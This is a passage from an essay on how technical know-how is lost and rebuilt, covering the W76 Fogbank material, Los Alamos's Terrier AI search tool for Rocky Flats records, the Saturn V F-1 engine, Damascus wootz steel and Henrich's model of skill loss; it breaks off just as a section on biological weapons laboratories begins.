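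In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats uninventing nuclear weapons as a goal. He argues that a state which wants its disarmament to be hard to reverse should unmake the whole system, including its materials, institutions and skills, tacit knowledge among them, and the meaning people attach to the weapons. His version of uninvention is more plausible than one that relies on forgetting alone, because the state would also have to replace the plants and organizations before it could build a bomb again.

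### Fogbank

The best-known loss of knowledge from the American programme involved a production process and had little to do with designers' judgement. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories and plants, began a programme to extend the W76's life that required new Fogbank.

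The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the programme in March 2009. The plant had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The old production facility was gone, so NNSA had to build a new one. The material first produced there was not good enough to use.

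Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained the cause in its second issue of 2009. The original Fogbank had depended on an impurity that its makers did not know mattered. A modern cleaning step, absent from the old process, was removing it. Once the new team understood this, they could control the impurity deliberately, which their predecessors had never done.

The Fogbank case fits what Collins called unrecognized knowledge less well than it seems to, because he used that term for habits, and the original makers owed their success more to their ingredients. Somebody who had trained beside them for years would have made good Fogbank with the old ingredients but failed with the cleaner ones. A retired worker brought back to the plant could not have named the impurity as the cause, though he might have noticed sooner that something about the batches was unfamiliar. The retirements and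 poor records did not cause the problem, but they may explain why it took so long to solve.

The Fogbank case also supports what one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources had told them years earlier. The source said that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", because nobody had known enough to specify everything that might be important. Fuller records of Fogbank would have helped only if they had included details of the ingredients that seemed unimportant at the time.

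Accounts of the case give different costs because they count different things. The GAO attributed $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year to the trouble with Fogbank. Another figure, $23 million, is what NNSA spent on developing a substitute material. Since the search for a substitute was part of the response to the trouble, adding the two sums may count some of the money twice. Extending the W76's life cost much more than either sum.

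The GAO blamed management. NNSA had known from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's greatest risks. It had planned to finish the new facility early enough to relearn the process, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier material as a backup. According to the GAO, NNSA did none of these effectively, so it had little time left when the batches failed.

This explains the overrun and the delay better than lost knowledge does. If the agency had followed its own plan, it would probably have produced the same bad batches in the pilot plant, years before the navy needed the warheads. Good management would have made the discovery cheaper, but it would not have prevented the bad batches, because no manager could have known about the impurity.

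The end of nuclear testing also made it harder to replace Fogbank with another material. The *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explains that computer simulations at the time could not show conclusively that a substitute would work as well as Fogbank. In the 1980s the laboratories could have tried one in a nuclear test.

Fogbank therefore supports a mild version of the uninvention thesis. After a gap of less than two generations, a rich country with a full weapons industry could not repeat one of its own processes from what remained. It then recovered the process within a few years and understood it better than before. A country that had closed its whole weapons complex might have dozens of such problems, and nobody knows how many it could solve in parallel.

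### Plutonium cores and an AI search tool

The United States is now resuming another interrupted process, the manufacture of plutonium cores, at Los Alamos. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made most of the country's cores until production stopped in 1989. In the spring 2026 issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, Jason Kritter, who runs the laboratory's data division, writes that the teams at Rocky Flats made thousands of cores and "documented every process in detail", and that staff now make better informed decisions as a result (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

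Kritter praises the records but doesn't mention a particular problem they solved. His praise seems to conflict with what MacKenzie and Spinardi heard about documentation, though even very detailed records can omit something that nobody thought important. In any case, Los Alamos starts from a better position than the Fogbank team did, because its own staff have worked with plutonium since the 1940s.

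The laboratory does not expect records to be enough, and Kritter also writes about mentoring and the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge. But there is a shortage of mentors. Brian Albright, a physicist there, says that more than half the staff have been at Los Alamos for less than five years. A new weapons designer once needed about five years to become useful, though most of these staff are not designers. Albright adds that staff are publishing fewer journal articles, even though the technical workforce is the largest in the laboratory's history.

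Los Alamos has also built an AI tool, Terrier, to search its classified documents, including those from Rocky Flats. It covers more than two million documents, and the laboratory plans to add more. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages the project, says her team calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents.

The developers first interviewed weapons experts and drew up a knowledge graph, a map of the main concepts in the field and the connections between them. They then used software to read the scanned pages and attach each document to the map, but the older software misread many pages and so filed them badly. In the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better software and used large language models to summarize them and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Users now type a question into a chatbot and can ask follow-up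 questions. Terrier returns results from relevant documents rather than a general answer written by the model.

Such a tool should be good at recovering relational knowledge that was written down but has since been forgotten. If an engineer explained in a 1975 memo why the plant had changed a supplier, a newcomer who doesn't know the memo exists can't use it. An experienced colleague would have mentioned it, and Terrier may now find it. By asking further questions, a newcomer might also discover that several groups had reported the same fault without knowing of one another.

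Terrier can't recover what nobody recorded. The designer who abandoned his textbook left no text for it to search, and the archive holds the retired man's knowledge of his test data only where he annotated it. Users also have to judge whether an old document is reliable and still applies, which they learn partly from people who were there. The first version of the knowledge graph drew directly on experts, and the newer method relies on them to catch the language model's mistakes. Once the last people who remember the work have gone, the laboratory will therefore depend on the tool most and find it hardest to check.

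Fogbank would make a good test. The laboratory could give Terrier only the documents that existed before the new facility opened, and ask staff who don't know the story to use it to find out why the batches failed. If the old papers describe the ingredients and how the plant prepared them, a patient user might notice that the cleaning step was new. If they don't, the staff will have to find the impurity in the laboratory, as the Fogbank team did.

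## The Saturn V's F-1 engine: drawings without the people who built it

Los Alamos can search the papers that Rocky Flats left behind, but according to a popular story, the plans for the Saturn V, the rocket that took American astronauts to the Moon, no longer exist. Vice's *The Vanishing Saturn V* describes several versions. In one, NASA would not pay to store the files. In another, which appeals to people who think the Moon landings were faked, the government destroyed them.

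NASA kept the plans for the Saturn V. An online discussion, *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans*, quotes Paul Shawcross of NASA's Office of Inspector General, who said in 2000 that the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, had the blueprints on microfilm and that a federal archive in Georgia had another 2,900 cubic feet (82 cubic metres) of Saturn documents. The National Archives' *Description of Records of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* lists test reports, engineering drawings, minutes and letters among the records from Marshall.

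Records this extensive could still have gaps, but two engineers at Pennsylvania State University were able to use them to reconstruct the development of one part of the F-1 engine. In *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, Oefelein and Yang (1993) traced the changes from one design to the next and collected the surviving test results in a database.

The Saturn V's first stage had five F-1 engines. Each burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second and produced about 6.8 million newtons of thrust. The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, delivered 98 of them, and 65 flew, the last in 1973. Day recounts in *A mighty thunderous silence* that Rocketdyne tried to save what its staff knew by taping interviews with people who had designed and made the engine, asking which parts had been difficult and what tricks they had learned. Few of the other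 builders in this history tried so deliberately to record what their staff knew while the skilled people were still available.

### What the drawings left out

Workers built the F-1 largely by hand, making thousands of welds, some of which took a day. Each engine had peculiarities that nobody recorded on the drawings. For example, when engineers at Marshall took apart a stored F-1 in 2012, they found that a drill had come down in the wrong place on the injector, a metal plate about 1.1 metres across that sprays fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber. The machinist, who was drilling by hand, had moved over and drilled the hole where it belonged, and the plate had stayed in the flight-ready engine.

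The drawing shows a newcomer where the hole should be, but not whether the stray mark matters. Erin Betts, one of the Marshall engineers, said a manufacturer today might throw away a part with such a flaw. She took the builders' decision to keep the flawed part as a sign that they fully understood what was important in their design. Like Collins's master baker, somebody had to judge which flaws were acceptable.

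Betts may give the builders too much credit, because they could also rely on tests, and a builder who can fire every engine before flight doesn't need to know in advance which flaws are harmless. This engine had run on a test stand for 240 seconds. Another, F-6049, was supposed to fly on Apollo 11, but the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket* reports that a glitch during a test in Mississippi grounded it.

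Other obstacles to copying the engine had little to do with skill and would have hindered even an experienced Rocketdyne machinist. Suppliers had stopped making the parts, and the special tools for assembling the engine had disappeared. Someone quoted in the online discussion said the real problem in rebuilding the rocket was the "hundreds of thousands of parts that are simply not manufactured any more".

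### How the engine came to burn steadily

The injector also gave the original team the most trouble. In a combustion chamber, a small rise in pressure at one spot can make the propellants there burn faster, which raises the pressure further. If the two stay in step, a pressure wave builds up. In the F-1, the wave usually ran around the chamber about 500 times a second. With the worst of three early injectors that Oefelein and Yang compare, the pressure swings reached about four times the average chamber pressure.

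Between January 1959 and May 1960 the team ran 44 tests with full-size injectors, and in 20 of them this combustion instability began by itself. On 28 June 1962 it destroyed a complete engine. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, ten more episodes followed, two of which also destroyed the engine, and NASA had no other way to reach the Moon. In October 1962 NASA began Project First, a programme devoted to the problem that ran until September 1966.

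Developing the F-1 took about 3,200 full-scale tests, some 2,000 of them in Project First. The team tried 14 patterns of holes in the injector and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal blades that stand up from the injector's face and divide it into compartments.

The engineers deliberately disturbed the combustion to test the engine's stability. Within a second of the engine reaching full power, they set off a 13.5-grain powder charge (a little under a gram) at the side of the chamber. The blast briefly raised the pressure to roughly double, and they measured how long the disturbance took to die away. They eventually set a limit of 45 milliseconds, in which the wave could circle the chamber about 22 times.

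None of the three early injectors recovered from an instability until the engineers cut off the propellants. Oefelein and Yang's figures show how much some later changes helped. The rows come from different versions of the injector, so the improvements do not simply add up:

| Change to an injector with baffles | Average time before | Average time after |
|---|---|---|
| Widening the fuel holes from 4.22 to 5.79 mm | No recovery | 183 ms |
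| Slowing the fuel further and making its jets meet farther from the plate | 183 ms | 27 ms |
| Angling the oxygen jets beside the baffles away from them | About 60 ms | Under 13 ms |

Theory contributed to the first two changes. Researchers at Princeton had found that the relative position of the fuel and oxygen sprays could keep a wave going, but only if most of the burning took place close to the injector. Wider holes slow the fuel and produce larger drops, which take longer to evaporate and so burn farther from the injector. The team knew from this what kind of change to try, but they had to find the dimensions by testing. When they chose the 5.79-millimetre holes, they had not yet tried to find the best fuel speed.

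The researchers understood the baffles less well. Earlier research had shown that baffles could weaken a wave moving across the chamber, and no F-1 injector without them ever recovered from the charge. But most of the burning happened beyond the baffles' tips, so the researchers could only guess why the baffles were necessary. The number of compartments had no consistent effect on how quickly the wave died. That finding rests on little evidence, because with the final type of hole pattern the team ran more than 1,300 tests with 13 compartments and only 12 with 4, 9, 21 or 53.

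The team also added parts that it later found unnecessary. Early in Project First, the engineers suspected that surges in the propellant flow were starting the waves, so they fitted small dams and flow diverters inside the injector. These made spontaneous instabilities rarer. The engineers removed the dams and diverters after other changes had made the burning much steadier and they had redesigned the dome that fed in the oxygen. Somebody copying a 1963 injector would have reproduced these fittings as carefully as the British laser builders tried to machine their electrodes.

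Little of this knowledge was tacit. Rocketdyne wrote its own *History* of Project First, and Oefelein and Yang drew on all 16 of its reports. Most of the gaps in the records are things nobody knew, as with the impurity in Fogbank. A builder could reproduce the final injector without knowing why 13 compartments worked, and would need an explanation only to change the design.

### Taking a stored engine apart

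In 2012 NASA was considering large kerosene engines for boosters on its new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). Nobody in Marshall's propulsion department had real experience with kerosene engines as big as the F-1. Betts and her colleague Nick Case, both young engineers, therefore proposed to take an F-1 apart. Case says in Seed Daily's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F1 Engine Gas Generator* that they began with the drawings, the data packages and an engine stored at Marshall.

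That engine, F-6090, dated from December 1968, and NASA had meant it for the cancelled Apollo 19 mission. *Resurrecting the F-1* (Gradl and Black, 2012), presented at a conference on 21 August 2012, describes the scanning. The scanner projected stripes onto the metal while two cameras recorded how the surface distorted them. Small stickers helped the software join the images. The team scanned the outside first and used the result to design replacements for the missing tools. For one awkward bolt, they printed an adapter from metal powder in less than half a day. They then dismantled the engine and scanned its parts one by one.

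3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* says that the blueprints were incomplete and that the engine had more than 400 major parts. The company was advertising its own scanning products, so it had a reason to stress the gaps. But the scan showed how the workers had actually made the engine, which even a full set of drawings would not have done, because drawings describe what the designers intended. The model was exact enough to include soot from a firing in the 1960s, but it could not show which of the engine's irregularities were deliberate.

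The team then prepared to fire the gas generator, a small burner whose exhaust drives the turbine for the engine's propellant pumps. They took one from F-6049, the engine rejected for Apollo 11, which the Smithsonian had kept in better condition. All the seals and gaskets had hardened or rotted, and plastics had changed so much since the 1960s that making working replacements took a good deal of chemistry. Engineers who had worked on the original F-1 also advised the team.

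NASA's *Saturn V F-1 Gas Generator Hot-fire Test* records a 20-second firing on 10 January 2013. The gas generator only ran the F-1's pumps, but it could produce about 138,000 newtons of thrust, more than some fighter aircraft engines. Marshall fired it 11 times, for 5 to 30 seconds each time, and companies interested in reviving the engine ran a second series in February. Instruments recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, and NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* explains that the digital results suit computer models better than the older data.

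Case and Betts said they had learned how robustly the designers had built the engine and how much of it depended on welding. Case admired the welds but noted that engineers now try to avoid them. They learned much of this from the hardware itself, and neither the drawings nor a short talk with a veteran could have replaced it. But the firings do not show that they could have made a new gas generator, because the original builders had made the metal parts.

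### The F-1B

The companies that used the gas generator wanted to build a new version of the whole engine. In October 2012 NASA gave a team led by Dynetics, an engineering company in Huntsville, a 30-month contract worth $73.3 million to study a booster for the SLS. Rocketdyne was part of the team. Each booster would have two F-1B engines, based on the F-1 and on a more powerful version, the F-1A, which Rocketdyne had tested but never flown. Day's *Burning thunder* gives the planned thrust as 8 million newtons, which could be reduced to 5.8 million.

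The team planned to build the F-1B without reproducing the old workmanship. It would make the combustion chamber and nozzle from 40 parts instead of 5,600, largely by replacing welded assemblies with a few big pieces. It would also leave out two of the most expensive components, the nozzle's extension and the large manifold that carried the turbine's exhaust into the nozzle. In the original engine, each step of the starting sequence mechanically set off the next. Computers would control most of the sequence in the F-1B.

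NASA then stopped studying upgrades of this kind for the SLS, and work on the F-1 ended when those studies did. Nobody built a complete F-1B, so its thrust and savings remained estimates.

### Losing a copy and losing a capability

A country can lose the ability to copy a device with the same materials and methods and still be able to make something else that does the same job. People who say that America "can't build the Saturn V any more" usually offer evidence that it can't copy the rocket, and conclude that it can't build anything that does the same job.

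The ability to build an exact copy of the F-1 has been lost, at least for anyone unwilling to spend a great deal on reviving old suppliers and training welders. It is easy to exaggerate how much this matters, because the original engines also differed from one another. A customer needs thrust, reliability and an acceptable price, and would have little reason to insist on a part that takes a day to weld if a cast one would work.

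The evidence that the ability to build the F-1 survived is good but indirect. In 1992 Rocketdyne studied what it would take to make the F-1A again, and Day's *A mighty thunderous silence* reports its figures. The company still employed 248 people with F-1 experience and could call on 76 who had retired. It estimated that reopening the production line would cost $315 million, apparently excluding the test stands, which was less than a fifth of the $1.77 billion, in comparable dollars, spent on developing the F-1. Rocketdyne hoped to win the work, so its estimate may have been optimistic, but in 1989 it had restarted production of an engine for the Delta rocket after a gap of 21 years.

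None of these projects ended because engineers had tried and failed to build an F-1, so the absence of new ones is weak evidence about anyone's skill. The 1992 plan lapsed along with the Space Exploration Initiative, the programme that would have needed the engine. Rocketdyne's price of $15 million an engine assumed an order of at least 40, at 10 to 12 a year. An SLS with two boosters would have used four F-1Bs per flight, and Day notes that NASA's budget allowed one flight every few years. At that rate, 40 engines would have lasted for decades.

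NASA needed more of the Space Shuttle's main engine, the RS-25, for the Space Launch System, and in 2015 it paid to restart production. L3Harris (2025), which now owns the manufacturer, reported that a new RS-25 had run for 500 seconds at up to 111 per cent of its rated thrust. The company said that it had replicated the engine's performance while changing its combustion chamber and nozzle. This was easier than reviving the F-1 because NASA still had RS-25s left over from the Shuttle and the break in production was much shorter.

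Rebuilding the F-1 would also bring back the problem of unstable burning. A kerosene engine of that size with a new combustion chamber might respond differently from the original to a disturbance, and the old tests can't rule this out. Its designers would have the records of Project First and far better computers than Rocketdyne had in 1959, but they would probably still have to set off charges in the chamber to check that the burning stayed stable.

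## Wootz steel: a craft lost and reconstructed

The smiths who forged the finest Damascus swords left little except the swords, whereas the F-1's builders left drawings, test reports and complete engines. *The History of Ultrahigh Carbon Steels* (Wadsworth and Sherby, 1997) notes that the surviving descriptions of the smiths' craft are vague and give no exact forging temperatures or cooling rates. In the 1990s an American bladesmith and a metallurgist nevertheless learned to make blades that match the old ones in surface pattern and internal structure. They found that the pattern depends on a trace of another metal, which the old smiths had no way of detecting.

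### The steel and its pattern

Wootz is the English name for a steel that Indian steelmakers made in closed crucibles. It contained about 1.5 per cent carbon, more than most modern steels, and solidified in cakes of roughly 2.3 kilograms. Merchants carried the cakes west, where smiths forged them into swords and daggers with pale, wavy lines on a nearly black surface. According to *Rethinking Damascus Steel* (2007), people took this pattern as a mark of quality, cost and status, and believed it had magical properties. Knifemakers also sell pattern-welded steel as Damascus. It looks similar, but they make it by hammering together layers of different steels.

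Researchers disagree about where smiths forged the swords. Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch (1998), in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*, place the forging in Damascus. Sherby and Wadsworth (2000), in *Ancient Blacksmiths, the Iron Age, Damascus Steels, and Modern Metallurgy*, think the best blades came from Persia and got their name from European traders who first saw them in the markets of Damascus. Central Asia also produced a lot of crucible steel, and *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* (2000) reports the discovery of a workshop at Merv, in Turkmenistan.

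Smiths made the best blades in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Verhoeven and colleagues date the last blades of the highest quality to around 1750, and the last blades with even a poor pattern to the early nineteenth century at the latest. Experts who met at New York University in 1985 knew of no living smith who could make such a blade.

The pattern comes from particles of iron carbide, a hard compound of iron and carbon. In a good blade these particles are about 6 thousandths of a millimetre across and cluster in bands 30 to 70 thousandths of a millimetre apart. When a smith polishes the blade and etches it with a corrosive liquid, the bands turn white and the steel between them turns dark. Many other old blades contain carbide particles scattered at random. Researchers had to work out what made the particles line up.

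### How a bladesmith and a metallurgist found the cause

John Verhoeven, a metallurgist at Iowa State University, suspected that the answer lay in how the cakes solidified. Verhoeven (2016) recalls that his first hypothesis, that slow cooling after forging would produce the bands, failed as soon as he and a student tested it. Meanwhile Alfred Pendray, a bladesmith in Florida, had made hundreds of ingots in a home-made furnace and forged them into blades. Several had the right pattern and internal structure, but many did not, and he didn't know why. The two began to collaborate after Pendray telephoned Verhoeven in 1988.

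Pendray did the melting and forging, and showed Verhoeven's students how to forge. Verhoeven measured temperatures in the furnace and during forging, and examined the steel under a microscope at successive stages. He left a chart recorder in the workshop so that Pendray could repeat a melt more exactly. William Dauksch, a retired vice president of the steel company Nucor, gave advice and arranged for Nucor to analyse the ingots.

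They published their technique in 1992 without knowing what made it work. For several years they investigated possible causes, including the crucible walls, the rate of cooling, and the glass and green leaves that Indian steelmakers put on top of the iron. Verhoeven thought the cause might be sulphur or phosphorus. He did not look for elements present in much smaller amounts because he was "biased against the idea" that so little could matter, which he later called a blind spot.

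Pendray noticed that he could make patterned blades consistently if he started with a mixture of Armco iron and Sorel iron. Armco iron is very pure, while Sorel iron, which he had got from a nearby foundry, is a high-carbon iron made from a Canadian ore. By the end of 1994 all eight of his melts with this mixture had worked and all three with Armco iron and graphite had failed, although his skill was the same in both sets.

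In late 1995 the team added small amounts of suspected elements to pure iron. Phosphorus and sulphur produced no pattern, but a mixture of vanadium, chromium and titanium did. The successful ingots contained less chromium than the plain ones and about the same amount of titanium, but they had 0.0085 per cent vanadium, compared with less than 0.001 per cent in the plain ones. Sorel iron contains about 0.03 per cent vanadium.

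One of the blades in the 1992 article came from an ingot without Sorel iron, so the team later analysed it. It contained 0.005 per cent vanadium and 0.09 per cent chromium, which must have come from the wrought iron Pendray had used. A reader who followed the published technique with another batch of iron might well have failed, and in 1992 neither Verhoeven nor Pendray could have explained why.

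### What vanadium does, and the museum blades

As a cake of wootz solidifies, branching crystals of nearly pure iron grow through it. Vanadium collects in the liquid between the branches, which freezes last. Hammering then flattens these vanadium-rich regions into thin sheets.

A smith has to reheat the steel many times during forging. If he keeps it 50 to 100 °C below the temperature at which all the carbide would dissolve, only the smaller particles disappear. Vanadium seems to slow the dissolving, so more particles remain in the sheets. As the steel cools, carbon collects on the remaining particles instead of forming new ones elsewhere. Repeated heating and cooling gradually moves the carbide into bands.

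Verhoeven and Pendray tested part of this explanation on two genuine old blades and two of their own. They heated the blades until all the carbide dissolved, which destroyed the bands, and then repeatedly heated them to a lower temperature. The bands began to return after a few cycles and, according to Verhoeven and colleagues, became clear after six to eight. Something that stayed in place while the carbide dissolved must therefore have determined where the bands formed. The evidence for how the particles grow selectively is weaker, and in 1998 the team called that mechanism unresolved.

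The experiments produced good bands with only 40 parts per million of vanadium (0.004 per cent), which is about a tenth of a gram in a whole cake. Molybdenum works about as well. Chromium, niobium and manganese can also produce bands.

To find out whether old blades contained these elements, the team obtained samples of four swords from the Berne Historical Museum. A collector had given the swords to a metallurgist, who published a study of them in 1924. One had too little carbon to be wootz. The team analysed the other three along with four more old blades:

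| Blade | Carbon (%) | Vanadium (parts per million) | Manganese (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berne sword 7 | 1.71 | 145 | 150 |
| Berne sword 9 | 1.41 | 50 | under 100 |
| Berne sword 10 | 1.79 | 270 | 300 |
| Old B | 1.51 | 40 | 100 |
| Figiel | 1.64 | 40 | 200 |
| Voigt | 1.00 | under 10 | 500 |
| Kard (a knife) | 1.49 | 60 | 100 |

Six of the seven blades have at least 40 parts per million of vanadium. The Voigt blade has almost none, but it has more than 400 parts per million of manganese, and the team had found that 200 can produce bands. Manganese is a reasonable explanation for this blade's bands, but a theory that allows any of five elements is harder to refute than one about vanadium alone. In his 2016 account, Verhoeven counts six blades, all with vanadium, and doesn't mention the seventh.

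All seven blades have bands, so the table can't show whether old blades without bands lacked these elements. Analysing a few of the unpatterned blades that are common in collections would be a better test. If those blades have as much vanadium, the difference probably lay in the forging.

### The rival account

Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby had announced a rediscovery of Damascus steel in 1979. They were studying modern steels with 1 to 2.1 per cent carbon when they realized that the old swords fell in the same range. Their method, as Wadsworth and Sherby describe it, has three steps and doesn't depend on a special impurity:

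- Heat the steel to about 1,200 °C, so that large grains of iron form.
- Cool it over several hours, so that carbide collects in a thick network along the boundaries between the grains.
- Reheat it to between 650 and 800 °C, which leaves most of the network intact, and work it heavily to break the network into layers of separate particles.

This produces a visible pattern. Taleff, Bramfitt and colleagues (2001), including Wadsworth and Sherby, used the method to roll a steel plate and reported surface markings similar to those of historical Damascus steels.

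Verhoeven's side set a stricter test, requiring a successful reproduction to match a wootz blade in chemical composition, surface pattern and the internal structure that causes the pattern. In *Damascus Steel-Part III* (1990), Verhoeven, Baker and colleagues forged blades by the Wadsworth–Sherby method and compared them with a genuine sword. The patterns looked somewhat alike to the naked eye but were "microscopically quite different".

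Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven*, a history of the dispute by the materials scientist Helmut Föll, covers the rest of the exchange. Wadsworth and Sherby replied in 1992 that the other side had not used their method as described and had chosen an atypical sword for comparison. When the argument resumed in 2001, Verhoeven and Pendray admitted that they had not followed the recipe exactly, but maintained that the pattern should have appeared anyway. Föll thinks the recipe will certainly produce carbide particles, but that getting them into proper layers takes luck. He also thinks some questions about the Verhoeven explanation remain open.

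The dispute resembles Collins's experimenters' regress, since the two sides disagreed about what counted as success. But they were partly answering different questions. The surface markings are enough if the goal is an attractive steel plate. Learning how the old smiths worked requires the stricter test, because quite different processes can leave similar markings.

Wadsworth and Sherby's evidence is weak by that test. A patterned steel they described in 1997 contained 1.5 per cent chromium and 1.6 per cent aluminium, whereas the seven old blades have less than 0.01 per cent chromium and hardly any aluminium. Pendray's blades are much closer to the originals.

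Even a perfect match would prove only that the old smiths could have worked this way. Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch (2004), in *The Continuing Study of Damascus Steel*, therefore looked for direct evidence in bars about three hundred years old from the armoury at Alwar in India. Pendray forged one further and the pattern appeared. The bar also had a rim of nearly pure iron, like the one he had learned to give his own ingots. Wootz contains so much phosphorus that it tends to crack when hammered hot, and a soft rim holds it together. He seems to have recovered at least this part of the original smiths' method.

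Other people may have reproduced the steel much earlier. *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* credits the Russian metallurgist Pavel Anosov with succeeding in the nineteenth century, and Föll says that Käthe Harnecker forged blades with wootz-like patterns in Solingen, Germany, by 1924. But Föll has never seen a good picture of Anosov's steel, and doesn't think Harnecker's patterns are as good as the best old ones.

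### How smiths could lose a craft without forgetting anything

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the craft ended because the ore changed. A smith needed cakes that contained the right trace elements, such as vanadium, and a heat treatment that let him forge the cakes without cracking them. He also needed to know that the pattern would appear only after he ground away the soft rim. He could teach an apprentice all of this except how to recognize the right cakes, because a cake with vanadium looks the same as one without it.

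Suppose that for several generations the cakes came from ore with enough vanadium, and then the mine ran out or the trade route closed. The smiths would have gone on heating and hammering, but no pattern would have appeared. They would eventually have stopped teaching a technique that no longer worked, and when the last of them died, their knowledge of heat treatment and grinding would have been lost. If good cakes had arrived fifty years later, there might have been nobody who knew how to work them.

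The modern experiments support the first part of this story. Bill Moran, a famous American bladesmith, forged a blade from an ingot of pure iron and carbon supplied by Verhoeven, and the blade had no pattern. Pendray also failed whenever he used only Armco iron. The makers of Fogbank had likewise relied on an impurity without knowing it, but they were not around to see their process fail. The smiths would have seen their own process fail and still been unable to find the cause.

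There is much less evidence that the ore changed. Verhoeven and colleagues had no measurements of trace elements in the Indian ores, and they say such data could test the theory. Smiths could have chosen good cakes without knowing about vanadium, by learning from experience which district's cakes took a pattern. Some writers think the good cakes all came from around Hyderabad in southern India. For the theory to hold, therefore, either those supplies must have stopped or merchants must have mixed up cakes from different places.

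Secrecy could have made the craft easier to lose. Verhoeven and colleagues think it likely that smiths taught the process only to their apprentices. If so, a few deaths or one bad decade could have ended it. But secrecy alone doesn't explain why the craft disappeared after surviving for centuries.

Other explanations concern trade and government. Guns made swords less useful, cheap European steel competed with Indian steel, and British rule restricted local smelting and the possession of arms. These pressures probably help explain why Indian steelmakers eventually stopped making wootz, but they explain the loss of the best patterns less well, because that happened around 1750, before Britain ruled much of India. English visitors could still watch Indian steelmakers make wootz in the early 1800s. Demand for expensive swords might have fallen earlier, but rich customers also bought them as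 symbols of rank, so guns need not have ended the market.

The ore theory fits this sequence best, since it allows for cakes still being made after the patterns disappeared. A shrinking market could produce the same sequence if the best smiths quit first, and there was probably more than one cause.

### Henrich's model of lost skills

Skills can also decline when the materials stay the same, because people copy one another imperfectly. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of this process to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania. Over about 8,000 years, Tasmanian societies probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears, boomerangs and other technology. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia, and Henrich argued that its population was too small to maintain difficult skills.

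In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than this person, but a few happen to do better. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak lies α below the skill of the person copied, and α is larger for skills that are harder to learn. β measures the curve's spread, or how much learners vary in what they end up doing.

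Suppose the skills of one generation have their peak at a. The properties of the Gumbel distribution then give

average skill = a + βε

expected skill of the best of N people = a + βε + β ln N

where ε is about 0.577. The next generation copies the best person, so its peak lies α below that person's skill and its average lies βε above the peak:

new average = a + βε + β ln N − α + βε

Subtracting the old average leaves the change in one generation:

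change = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill declines when this is negative. Setting it to zero gives the population at which skill just holds steady:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

If α/β is 7, N* is e^6.42, or about 616. With 300 learners the average falls by about 0.72β each generation, and with 1,200 it rises by about 0.67β. More learners help because at least one of them is more likely to do unusually well, and everyone in the next generation can copy that person.

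The threshold is very sensitive to α/β. Raising the ratio from 7 to 8 increases the threshold from 616 to about 1,674. Applying the formula to a real craft would require measuring α and β on a common scale of skill, so 616 only illustrates how the model works.

Wootz may not fit the model well. When an ore runs out, every smith who depends on it fails at once, however many there are. Secrecy also breaks the assumption that everyone can learn from the best practitioner, because an apprentice copies his own master. A region with a thousand smiths in closed workshops would behave more like many small populations than one large one. In a population of 20 learners, skill holds steady only if α/β is below about 3.6.

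Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argued that Henrich's model and a later one based on it connect population size with culture only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. If the quality of copies follows a normal distribution, exceptionally good copies are rarer than Henrich assumed, so adding people to a large group helps less than his formula implies. Defenders of the model replied that the critics had ignored findings that link population size to rates of innovation.

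The evidence from real societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Collard was also one of the 2016 critics. Among hunter-gatherers, however, the risk of running short of food predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a review by Collard and others in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population hypothesis. These studies count tools and their parts, which is only an indirect measure of how well people make them. Contact with outsiders may also matter. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models how groups that meet can combine their inventions into new ones.

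Henrich's formula also implies that making a skill easier to copy can do more than recruiting learners. Halving α/β from 7 to 3.5 lowers the threshold from 616 people to about 19. A furnace record and a list of trace elements should make wootz easier to copy, and other smiths now work with such knowledge. Knife Steel Nerds' *Damascus, Steel and Knife Properties* describes how one of them, Spencer Sandison, adds a little niobium to his ingots in place of vanadium. Parts of the craft are still hard, even with written knowledge. In 2016 Verhoeven knew of several smiths who claimed to make these blades, but to his knowledge only Pendray had reproduced the most elaborate old design, a ladder of pale rungs with roses between them.

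## Biological laboratories and weapons programmes

When biologists move a method to a new laboratory, their materials may change without their knowing it, as may have happened to the wootz smiths. Cells and microbes respond to small differences in water, chemicals and handling, and they also evolve. People who study biological weapons therefore disagree about how much a written method, or a computer program that can explain one, would help somebody who has never done the work.

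### Why documents and samples were not enough

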